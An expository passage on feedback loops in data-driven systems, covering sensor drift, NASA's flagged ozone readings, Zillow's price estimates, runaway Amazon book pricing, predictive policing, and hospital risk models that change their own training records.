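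Random scatter would occasionally push a reading over the threshold. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the alarm would sound about once a year for a healthy sensor and about five times a year for the drifting one. An engineer might well dismiss five isolated alarms as noise, especially if the next day's reading looks normal.

A sudden fault does set off the alarm, but only briefly. If the reading jumps by four standard deviations and stays there, the alarm sounds for eight days. By the ninth, the faulty readings have raised the average enough to bring the gap below three standard deviations. The -1 values became normal in the shop's training data in the same way.

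With a window of 120 days instead of 30, the gap for the drifting sensor would just exceed three, but a slower drift would still go undetected. Comparing each reading with the sensor's original level would reveal the drift after 60 days, but it would not show whether the sensor or the air had changed. To tell the two apart, the engineer needs to expose the sensor to something whose true value is known.

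Retraining a model to correct for drift also requires labels that don't depend on the drifting sensor. It helped with the gas sensors because the labels came from the computer that released the gas. If a pipeline takes its labels from the sensor, for example by recording "polluted" whenever the reading passes a limit, each new model will fit the drifted labels, and its accuracy measured against those labels may stay high.

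### The ozone hole and the flagged readings

The best-known case of a check rejecting true readings involves no machine learning. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, and scientists measure the amount of ozone above a given place in Dobson units. A hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. In October 1978, NASA launched the Nimbus-7 satellite with two ozone instruments. One of them, the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer, made about 50 million measurements a year.

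NASA's software flagged any value below 180 units as possibly wrong. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the data, explain the technical reason in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The satellite measured reflected ultraviolet light, and the software estimated ozone from this using 21 standard profiles of how ozone typically varies with height. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process anything far outside that range. In addition, no one had reported a reliable value below 180 before 1983.

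In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, showing that October ozone there had declined for years and had fallen below 200 units in 1983. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground instrument that measures the ultraviolet light reaching it. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, one of Shanklin's first tasks at the Survey was to check and correct the instrument's data.

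NASA's software flagged doubtful ozone data but never discarded them, according to McPeters, then head of the agency's Ozone Processing Team. He was replying to Pukelsheim, a mathematician trying to trace the widespread story that NASA had missed the discovery of the ozone hole because its computers had thrown away the low values. Pukelsheim had heard the story from colleagues, none of whom could supply any facts, and he printed the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters attributed the myth to a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing at the time and had answered a question wrongly on television.

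According to first-hand accounts, NASA was about nine months behind with its processing, so the team did not reach the October 1983 data until mid-1984 (the accounts differ on whether this was June, July or August). The number of flags rose suddenly. The scientists first suspected the satellite, which was well past its planned life of one year, but soon ruled out a malfunction. They then compared its readings with the only Antarctic ground data they had, from the South Pole station. The station reported a normal 300 units, while the satellite showed fewer than 180.

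The South Pole station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and their colleagues later withdrew the data. But the station had been a trusted reference, so the NASA team doubted a correct result. New South Pole data in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary to a conference in Prague. Farman's paper appeared before the conference. In August 1985, Bhartia presented the first satellite map of the ozone hole at the conference, showing that the loss extended over the whole continent.

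McPeters and Bhartia had reason to defend their own team, but the conference summary supports them. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017) includes the summary as submitted. Schmidt writes that he had often repeated the popular version himself before he looked for a source. Farman was more critical of NASA. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had flagged some 70 per cent of the October data while no one was looking. But he did not work on the NASA team, and by his own dates NASA knew of the low values by about January 1985, before his paper came out. He agreed that NASA had not deleted the data.

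The check did keep true readings out of the ordinary results, as in the popular story. Such a filter does more harm as the event it hides becomes more extreme. Suppose half the readings over a region are 220 units and half are 160, and the filter flags the low half. The true mean is 190, but the mean of the unflagged readings is 220. If the low half falls to 120, the true mean drops to 170 while the unflagged mean stays at 220. A model trained only on the unflagged readings would learn that very low ozone does not occur.

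### Remedies and their costs

An operator needs a reference to detect slow drift. Dennler and colleagues recommend exposing gas sensors to a known gas at short intervals. If each measurement took as long as those in the 2012 experiment, hourly measurements would take up about a tenth of the device's time, and the operator would also have to pay for the gas and the equipment to release it. For satellites, Bhartia and McPeters argue that scientists must keep collecting good measurements from instruments within the atmosphere, such as those carried by balloons. These measurements also supply the standard profiles, so a shortage of them can weaken both the original estimate and the check on it.

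The South Pole data show that a reference can also fail. When two instruments disagree, an operator knows that at least one is wrong but not which. A third can often settle the question, and in this case others existed. Halley Bay did not send its data to the international archive. Syowa, a Japanese station, had recorded low ozone in 1982, but few people noticed its results when they appeared. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the Halley values. His letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data, and nobody had processed those data yet anyway. Schmidt therefore sees the episode as a failure of communication between groups more than of trust in an algorithm.

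Extra instruments also help only as far as their errors are independent. If each of $n$ sensors has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$ (the square of the standard deviation) and all of them share another error with variance $\tau^2$, the variance of their average is

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging 16 sensors reduces a typical error of 1 to 0.25 if the sensors share no error. If they also share an error of 1, the average has a typical error of 1.03, and adding more sensors would barely reduce it. The two ozone instruments on Nimbus-7 had this problem. Both lost accuracy within a year because contaminants settled on their optical surfaces, and both relied on the same standard profiles.

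Calibrating sensors against one another can create a shared error. Fonollosa, Fernandez and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration transfer and drift counteraction in chemical sensor arrays using direct standardization*, calibrate one master device fully and use a small number of samples to extend its calibration to others. This saves a manufacturer much work. But if the master reads 10 per cent too high, the others probably will too, and their agreement will not be evidence that they are right. The operator needs to check at least some devices against a reference that was not used to calibrate the master.

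Keeping raw data lets people correct a bad decision later. NASA's scientists could recover the low ozone values by adding profiles for smaller totals and processing the measurements again. They had done similar work before. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls work in the late 1970s to reprocess data from 1970 and 1971. The main drawback of keeping raw data is the storage it needs. At 100 readings a second from each sensor, the raw recordings behind the 2012 gas dataset would contain nearly eight billion numbers, while the published version has fewer than two million.

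Someone must also look at the readings the check rejects. No one could inspect each of the roughly 137,000 ozone readings that arrived daily, but a person can read a monthly map of the flagged ones. Transmission errors would probably scatter across the map, whereas the flags of October 1983 clustered over Antarctica. Farman complained that agencies would spend millions on a satellite but not one salary on a person to look at its data. According to Bhartia and McPeters, people did look and found the anomaly within hours, but they needed from June until the autumn to confirm that it was real. A pipeline that withholds suspect records, as the online shop could, would have had to train its models without those readings during those months.

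## Online price estimates that influence the prices they learn from

A published estimate of a house's value may change what someone pays for the house. Zillow, the leading American property website, shows its estimate, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. A machine-learned model calculates it from public records, details that owners enter and the prices of comparable homes nearby. In March 2022, Zillow gave the Zestimate's median error as 6.9 per cent for homes not for sale and 1.9 per cent for those on the market. The second figure is probably lower because Zillow uses the asking price once a home is listed.

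Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) trace Zillow's price estimate, the Zestimate, through a home sale in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, a working paper without peer review. An owner looks at the Zestimate and sets a listing price. Zillow then updates the estimate, and buyers see both numbers while deciding what to offer. The sale price goes into new estimates for that home and for comparable ones, whose owners may be the next to sell. The estimates can therefore influence the data used for later estimates, even though the sale prices in that data are ones people actually paid.

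### How much of an error returns

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a house is worth 400,000 dollars and its estimate is 20,000 too high. If 30 per cent of that error passes into the sale price, the buyer pays 6,000 too much. If 50 per cent of the sale's error then passes into the next estimate, that estimate is 3,000 too high. The loop gain is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, which means each round keeps 15 per cent of the previous error. The error therefore falls to 450 dollars after the second round and to less than 70 after the third. Even if the model added a new bias of 20,000 dollars in every round, the total error would settle at $20{,}000/0.85$, or about 23,500 dollars.

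The second percentage depends on how many homes share the error. If an estimate averages 20 comparable sales and one was 20,000 dollars too high, the average rises by 1,000 dollars. If all 20 were too high by that amount, the average rises by the full 20,000. An error shared by a whole neighbourhood can therefore pass in full from sales to estimates, and the loop gain then equals the fraction of the estimate's error that reaches the sale price.

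Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, define the market's reliance on an online estimate as the fraction of a change in the estimate that carries over to the expected sale price. They measured reliance on Zillow's Zestimate at about 15 per cent, so a Zestimate 10,000 dollars higher would raise the expected sale price by 1,500 dollars. They accept that errors about individual homes fade at such levels, but they worry that reliance may grow.

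### Why the estimate can look too accurate

In a theoretical model, each buyer and seller starts with a private valuation of the home. These valuations are right on average, and their errors are independent. Each person then sees a website's price estimate and gives it a weight of $\alpha$ and their own valuation a weight of $1-\alpha$. The website retrains its algorithm in every round, using the average sale price of similar homes.

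Nobody can observe a home's true value, so the website judges its accuracy by comparing its estimates with sale prices. It publishes the result and people believe it. They choose their reliance with a standard formula for combining two uncertain measurements,

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \hat\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the typical error of a private valuation and $\hat\sigma$ is the published error of the estimate. A smaller published error leads to more reliance.

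Comparing estimates with sale prices understates their error because the estimates have already influenced those prices. If an estimate is too high by $e$, the sale price is too high by $\alpha e$, and the website records an error of only $(1-\alpha)e$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an estimate that is 10,000 dollars too high appears to be off by 5,000 dollars. People see the smaller published error and rely on the estimate more, which makes the next published error even smaller. Malik and Manzoor call the algorithm overconfident.

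The example uses homes worth $1 million, with a typical private error of $10,000. The table repeats the two steps for an estimate with a measured error of $20,000 before anyone saw the estimate, and for a more accurate one with an initial error of $14,100.

| Round | Reliance, less accurate estimate | Published error (dollars) | Reliance, more accurate estimate | Published error (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
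| 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 14,100 |
| 1 | 20% | 16,000 | 33% | 9,400 |
| 2 | 28% | 14,400 | 53% | 6,700 |
| 3 | 33% | 13,500 | 69% | 4,300 |
| 5 | 38% | 12,500 | 95% | 700 |
| Eventually | 50% | 10,000 | 100% | 0 |

In the first case, people end up trusting the estimate as much as their own judgment, although its true typical error is about 18,700 dollars. In the second, every home eventually sells for exactly its estimate, so the published error is zero. A shared error then has a loop gain of one, so it no longer dies out. The market moves to full reliance when the estimate's starting error is less than twice people's own. The first example is at that threshold, so improving the algorithm can lead people to rely on it completely.

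Malik and Manzoor also claim that the loop increases the estimate's true error. Their derivation seems to contain a sign error, because the only term in their simplified formula that depends on reliance gets smaller as reliance grows. The term is small, though, and the argument about overconfidence does not depend on it.

### When sellers lose

A painting worth 100 dollars illustrates the effect on sellers. People's private valuations range from 80 to 120, but after they have talked and bargained, the painting sells for between 96 and 104. If everyone also sees an estimate of 110 and gives it half the weight in their valuation, the valuations move closer together but centre on 105, and the painting sells for between 103 and 107. Bargaining can correct errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone shares.

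The estimate saves home sellers time but makes sale prices less predictable, so some homes sell for too much and others for too little. In the model, sellers who care only about the average result always gain. Risk-averse sellers, who would accept a slightly lower average for a more predictable price, can do worse than with no algorithm. When the market relies fully on the estimate, this happens if the estimate's true error is large enough compared with the error in people's own judgments. If the estimate's error is too large, however, the market may not come to rely on it fully. The danger is therefore greatest when the estimate is accurate enough for everyone to rely on it but still has enough error to leave risk-averse sellers worse off. Patient sellers are more exposed because they benefit less from a quick sale.

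Malik and Manzoor used Zillow data to check the model's assumptions, but they say this does not confirm its predictions. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the price range it displays around each estimate widened from an average of 22.7 per cent to 24.7 per cent, even though the estimates had become more accurate. They think Zillow may have been correcting earlier overconfidence, but the company could have had other reasons.

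### What changes to the algorithm revealed

It is hard to measure how much people rely on the Zestimate, because something that raises a home's value, such as a new railway station, may raise both the estimate and the sale price even if nobody visits Zillow. Fu and colleagues therefore used changes in the Zestimate that were unrelated to changes in the homes. These occurred in April, June and October 2019, when Zillow updated its algorithm and most estimates changed suddenly.

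The researchers collected the web pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. These pages recorded the estimates people had seen, whereas Zillow's graphs of past Zestimates are recalculated with its latest algorithm. For each update, the researchers worked out how the estimate changed for homes with particular features. If an update added value to garages, for example, they could compare the listing prices of homes with and without garages before and after the update. This method, known as instrumental variables, is valid if buyers and sellers did not change their own opinion of garages at the same time.

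Fu and colleagues found that a 1 per cent higher Zestimate before listing raised the listing price by 0.73 per cent. The effect fell to 0.58 per cent when they used only homes listed within about a month of an update, for which the method is most reliable. After listing, a 1 per cent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08 per cent among homes with the same listing price. This sale-price estimate is based on 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh and excludes Texas, which does not require people to disclose sale prices. Without the June update, the estimate falls to 0.05 per cent and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

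Prices clearly affect the estimates too, as Zillow openly says. In the data, Zestimates move towards the listing price as soon as a home goes on the market, then towards the sale price. The size of the effect is less clear. Listing prices 1 per cent higher were associated with Zestimates 0.565 per cent higher on the day after listing, but the figure was already 0.539 per cent on the day before, when Zillow could not yet have reacted. Malik and Manzoor report that when a home sold for 10,000 dollars more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by at least 2,000 dollars each. This is also a correlation, and some of it may reflect news that affected the whole neighbourhood.

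### Do the disturbances fade?

Fu and colleagues put their measurements into a simulation of 10,000 comparable homes, each with an underlying sale price of 100. After 20 simulated weeks, they changed all the estimates by random amounts, with an average increase of 20 per cent. Listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. When the researchers disturbed one week's sale prices instead, the effect lasted about 20 weeks. Each step passed on only part of the disturbance, and averaging across homes cancelled errors in opposite directions. Zillow also tends to hide a Zestimate that is far from the listing price, and adding such a rule to the simulation sped up recovery.

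The disturbance faded almost by construction, because the researchers gave each home a fixed underlying price and multiplied every departure from it by numbers below one. The result therefore depends on those numbers. A higher listing price affects the simulated sale price only by raising the updated Zestimate, so an extra dollar on the listing price adds about 5 cents to the sale price. In the real data, a 1 per cent higher listing price went with a 0.94 per cent higher sale price. If all of that association were causal, about $0.73 \times 0.94 = 0.69$ of an initial error would reach the sale price through the listing price. With the Zestimate's direct effect of 0.08, the total would be roughly 0.8. A single shared error would still die out, but it would take about three rounds to halve, and a constant bias would grow fivefold. Malik and Manzoor's 15 per cent suggests that the true figure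 is much lower.

Fu and colleagues used the pandemic to test whether the loop amplified disturbances in real prices. They took homes listed in the four weeks before the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, whose sellers found buyers only afterwards. In some postcodes these homes sold for unexpectedly high prices relative to their listing prices, and in others for unexpectedly low ones. If the loop amplified these disturbances, prices in the two groups of postcodes should have drifted further apart. Among homes listed in May and June, sale prices were 4.7 per cent higher in the first group, after allowing for differences between the homes. Among those listed in November and December, they were 2.7 per cent lower, a difference not distinguishable from zero.

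This is evidence against lasting amplification of sale prices, but the measurements are noisy. The gap in the Zestimates shown before listing was 4.8 per cent in May and June and 4.0 per cent in November and December. The later gap was not statistically significant, mainly because it was measured less precisely. Estate agents also base their advice on recent local sales, so the test captures the behaviour of the whole market and cannot isolate Zillow's part in it.

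The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fu and colleagues measured how strongly people responded to the Zestimate in 2019 and kept that response constant in their simulation. Malik and Manzoor ask what happens if the response grows as the published error shrinks. Researchers would have to measure the response again over several years to find out whether it does.

### Who gains from the estimate

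Even a fallible estimate may help people who know little about prices. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Runshan Fu and four other researchers, *Marketing Science*) used data on 4,027 homes listed in Pittsburgh in 2019 to model what would have happened without Zillow's Zestimate. According to *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the estimate raised sellers' profits by 4.36 per cent on average. It raised buyers' surplus, the difference between what a home is worth to them and what they pay, by 5.94 per cent. Sellers who were surer of what their home was worth could wait for a buyer who particularly wanted it.

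Zillow's price estimates were less accurate in poorer neighbourhoods, but people there gained more from them because they had been less certain of what homes were worth. Among sellers whose homes Zillow had undervalued, only 44 per cent made more profit than they would have without the estimate.

These figures come from a model of the market, not from an experiment that withheld Zestimates in Pittsburgh. The model leaves out bidding wars and treats the Zestimate as unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero, according to Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, an earlier summary from Carnegie Mellon University. The study therefore estimates how useful the information is to people who see it, but does not address the growing overconfidence that Malik and Manzoor predict.

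### Two programs and a book about flies

A loop gain above one amplifies price changes. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new copies, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

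Both sellers of new copies evidently used pricing programs. Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied the price by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684.$$

At 27 per cent a day, the price doubled about every three days. Soon after the discovery, bordeebook was asking 3,536,675.57 dollars. Eight more rounds multiply that by $1.2684^8 \approx 6.70$, giving a price within 50 dollars of the 18 April peak of 23,698,655.93. A book that started at 100 dollars would reach that peak in 52 rounds. On 19 April profnath's price fell to 106.23 dollars, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to 134.97.

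Both programs used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and neither ratio changed as the prices rose. Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed a margin. But neither rule had an upper limit or accounted for the used copies on the same page.

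A little outside information would have stopped the climb. If bordeebook's program had averaged its usual result with a fixed $50, each round would have multiplied the old price by 0.634 and added $25, and the price would have settled at about $68.

### What holds house prices back

A house price enters Zillow's sales data only after a buyer has agreed to pay it, whereas the two booksellers' prices could rise without anyone buying the book. The buyer has usually seen the house and can bargain or choose another. The owner may know about a renovation that is missing from Zillow's records. These factors give people reasons to depart from the estimate, so they rely on it less and the loop gain is lower.

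Zillow could also correct its published error by dividing it by $1-\alpha$, if it knew the reliance $\alpha$. In the first example, this turns 10,000 dollars back into 20,000. Malik and Manzoor suggest measuring reliance by hiding the estimate for randomly chosen homes or by adding small random errors to some estimates, though they think scrutiny of the housing market may make adding errors impractical. The website could also train only on homes that sold while their estimates were hidden, but buyers might still look up similar homes. Hiding estimates would also drive away visitors and, if the Pittsburgh results are right, deprive buyers and sellers of useful information.

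Private knowledge probably protects against errors in the estimate better for some houses than for others. In *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, Yu (2020) studied 120,482 sales and, according to Fu and colleagues' summary, found that people rely more on the Zestimate when other information about a home is harder to process. Outside advice also helps only if it is independent of the Zestimate. If an estate agent looks up the Zestimate before suggesting a price, the suggestion may seem like a second opinion to the seller, but it will contain part of the same error.

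## Police patrols and hospital alerts that decide what gets recorded

Predictions about crime and illness can determine whether an event is recorded at all, whereas an online estimate can shift the price of a house but the sale is still recorded. Police find most drug offences where they patrol, so a program that chooses patrol areas also influences where its own data shows offences. If a hospital program warns that a patient's kidneys are about to fail and doctors prevent the failure, the record shows a patient who had the warning signs but whose kidneys did not fail. Every entry in both sets of records can be true, so a check for false or implausible values would find nothing to reject.

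### Drug arrests in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, published its algorithm, which is adapted from earthquake models. Each recorded crime raises the predicted crime rate for the same area, and the effect fades with time.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but police made about 200 times more drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents than elsewhere. They then ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square of a city grid for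 extra patrols. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

In that test, the algorithm's output did not affect the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime in any square the algorithm flagged, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The gap in predicted rates between flagged squares and the rest widened. The assumption also seems to limit the loop, because the extra crimes are a fixed fraction of the original count, so no square's record could end up more than a fifth too high.

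The survey method places drug use at people's homes, which may not be where the police would find it. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The group adds that the feedback result does not depend on the survey, since even representative data would become unrepresentative once officers found extra crime in flagged squares. The feedback argument supports the second simulation but not the comparison between racial groups, which relies on the survey. Oakland's police rejected the software, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, so neither simulation describes actual patrols.

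### Two districts and an urn

The feedback loop can become much stronger if patrols are the only source of data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents the record as an urn of red and black balls. A city has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to A if it was red or B if it was black. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of that colour. A district's share of the balls therefore represents its share of past discoveries and determines its chance of getting the next patrol.

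Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts and, for simplicity, that the officer finds one every day. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first patrol goes to A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and A's chance of the second patrol is 2/3. After another discovery there, its chance is 3/4. The probability that the first three discoveries all fall in A is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4},$$

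and B has the same chance. Half the time, then, three days are enough to make one district look four times as criminal as the other. If the officer tossed a fair coin each morning, all three discoveries would fall in one district only a quarter of the time.

The split eventually settles at a random level. From this start, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, so in one case out of five a single district ends up with at least 90 per cent of the patrols. A larger initial record makes the result less random but preserves any imbalance already in the record. Police had recorded 609 past incidents in Oakland's busiest area and 379 in the second busiest. Even if crime in the two areas were equal, an urn that began with those numbers would settle at about 62 per cent for the first area, give or take three points. The imbalance persists because the loop gain is one: on average,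 a district with 62 per cent of the balls gets 62 per cent of the patrols and 62 per cent of the new balls.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually receives every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove this for an example with a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B. The process may take a very long time, though. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and chance plays no part, the number of A's balls grows as the 10/11 power of the number of B's, and B reaches 90 per cent of the patrols only after more than 30 billion discoveries.

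Discarding old data can speed this up, because each new discovery then counts for more. PredPol trains on a limited window of recent data, which Ensign and colleagues imitated by giving each ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. They compared Oakland's two busiest areas, treating estimated drug use as the true crime rate. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but its share moved towards 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

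Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and discoveries equal weight, the loop no longer ran away, but the busiest area's share of patrols still settled at the wrong level, about 60 per cent by their formula. Near that level, raising the area's share of patrols by 10 points raises its share of new records by about 3 points, a loop gain of roughly 0.3. Crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary and car theft, should therefore be less exposed to the loop than drug offences. This assumes that residents report crimes at the same rate everywhere and that patrols do not change that rate.

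### Correcting for where the officers went

If police go to A on 90 per cent of days and to B on 10 per cent, they will discover nine times as many crimes in A even when the true rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding each discovery with a probability equal to the chance of a patrol in that district. The program ignores 90 per cent of the discoveries in A and 10 per cent of those in B. If $\lambda$ is the chance of finding a crime on any patrol, the expected number of new records per day is

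$$0.9 \times \lambda \times 0.1 = 0.09\,\lambda \quad \text{in A}, \qquad 0.1 \times \lambda \times 0.9 = 0.09\,\lambda \quad \text{in B}.$$

The record now reflects the crime rates rather than the patrols. A program could instead keep every discovery and count each as 1 divided by the chance of a patrol there, so that a crime in A counts as about 1.1 and a crime in B as 10. Survey statisticians use this weighting when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Either method changes only the input data, so a police force could apply it without altering the vendor's software. In year-long simulations of PredPol itself, the corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the right share.

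The correction discards data, and in the example the program keeps only 18 per cent of all discoveries. It also requires every area to have some chance of a patrol. The simulations chose the day's district with a weighted coin, but Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol as sending officers to the areas with the highest predictions. An area that never reaches the top of the list produces no discoveries, and no weight can make up for that. In a city with hundreds of grid squares, some would have such a small chance of a patrol that a single discovery there would count hundreds of times.

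The correction also accounts only for where officers went, not for what they did there. If they search twice as many people per shift in A as in B, A will appear to have about twice the crime, and the corrected record will still contain that error. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries and reports do not track the true crime rate.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

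*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial with real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Some patrols followed the algorithm's forecasts and others followed predictions by the department's crime analysts. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such studies, the algorithm's patrols reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by an average of 7.4 per cent per 1,000 minutes of patrol time, compared with the analysts' patrols.

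In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined the arrests made during the trial and found no significant differences in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm, so they had an interest in the result, but the random assignment makes the comparison stronger evidence than a simulation.

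The result suggests that replacing the analysts with software did not make arrests more unequal during the trial. It does not show that either group's arrests matched actual offending. Lum and Isaac point out that human analysts often use the same police data, and if both methods sent officers to the same heavily policed streets, the proportions would be similar. To test the feedback loop, researchers would need to run the two methods in separate areas long enough to see whether the records diverged. The trial also targeted crimes that victims usually report, so the loop should be weaker than for Oakland's drug offences.

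### When treatment changes the lesson

Hospital records cannot show what would have happened to a patient without treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. A score called ASPRE estimates each woman's risk early in pregnancy, and doctors can give aspirin to those at high risk. If researchers later refit the score to the hospital's records, the data will include many women who had the warning signs but, after taking aspirin, never developed the condition. The new score will then underestimate the risk for the next woman with those signs.

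Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also imagine a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it. Suppose that many patients are like this, and that doctors treat a proportion of them equal to the predicted risk $r$. The rate in the next set of records is

$$r' = 0.5(1-r) + 0.1r = 0.5 - 0.4r.$$

The first model correctly predicts 50 per cent, so doctors treat half of these patients and 30 per cent have a clot. The next model predicts 30 per cent, doctors treat fewer patients, and the rate rises to 38 per cent. After a few more rounds, the prediction settles at about 36 per cent. The loop gain is −0.4, so each prediction is closer to this final value than the last and misses it in the opposite direction. Doctors now treat 36 per cent of these patients instead of 50, and 36 per cent have a clot instead of 30. The prediction matches the recorded rate, so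 a standard accuracy check would not detect the problem.

A strict threshold would be worse. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent, the first model leads them to treat everyone, and the recorded rate falls to 10 per cent. A second model trained on those records leads them to treat no one, so the rate rises back to 50 per cent and the cycle repeats.

### One model's effect on another

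In a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated what would happen to later records if hospital staff acted on models' predictions. They used about 130,000 critical care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within five days of admission to intensive care. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios.

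| What the simulated hospital did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Used a mortality model, then retrained it | The model lost 9 to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| Used a kidney-injury model, then created a mortality model | The mortality model lost 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. If a mortality model originally left 80 out of 100 survivors unflagged, a loss of 9 to 39 per cent would reduce that number to between 49 and 73, and false alarms would rise from 20 to between 27 and 51. Specificity probably falls because the new data include patients whom treatment saved but who otherwise closely resemble those who died. This makes the two groups harder for the retrained model to separate.

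In the second scenario, using one model can damage the data used to train another model with a different purpose. Kidney injury can lead to death, so staff who prevent the injury also prevent some deaths. The records then link early signs of kidney trouble with survival, even if the hospital has never used a mortality model. When two models run together, treatment prompted by one can make the other's prediction out of date before anyone reads it. Vaid called the result a "model-eat-model world". His co-author Girish Nadkarni cautioned against concluding that predictive models are unreliable, and said they need regular maintenance, like other medical tools.

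A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a machine for oxygenating blood outside the body only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance, so staff withhold the machine and the patient dies. After more such deaths, the updated model predicts a zero per cent chance. The machine may meanwhile have improved enough to save these patients, but, as with the unpatrolled district, the decision to withhold it prevents staff from collecting the evidence that would show this.

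### Evidence from systems in use

The simulations assume how much treatment changes outcomes. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, gives some indication of the size of this effect for alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A before-and-after study of one system reported 17 per cent fewer deaths than expected. If the alerts caused the whole reduction, about one in six patients who would have died is now recorded as a survivor. Assuming that all patients benefited equally, a model refitted to those records would estimate a risk of about 25 per cent for patients whose risk without the alerts would be 30 per cent. Another study found an 18.7 per cent reduction when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, but staff may respond faster to some patients than others for reasons that also affect survival. Neither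 study randomly assigned patients, so the real effects could be smaller.

Scotland has built a national model from records that an earlier model may have affected. The SPARRA score predicts each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors can use it to plan care. The third version came into use in 2012/13. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth, which was developed from records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. If a doctor used the earlier score to prevent an admission, the training data would have shown a high-risk patient who stayed well.

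The same problem complicates the comparison between the two versions. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, about 4,000 more in the new version's group later had an emergency admission. The new version may predict better, but if doctors prevented admissions among people with high scores from the old version, those cases would count as errors by the old version. The size of this effect depends on how often doctors acted on the scores and how well their actions worked.

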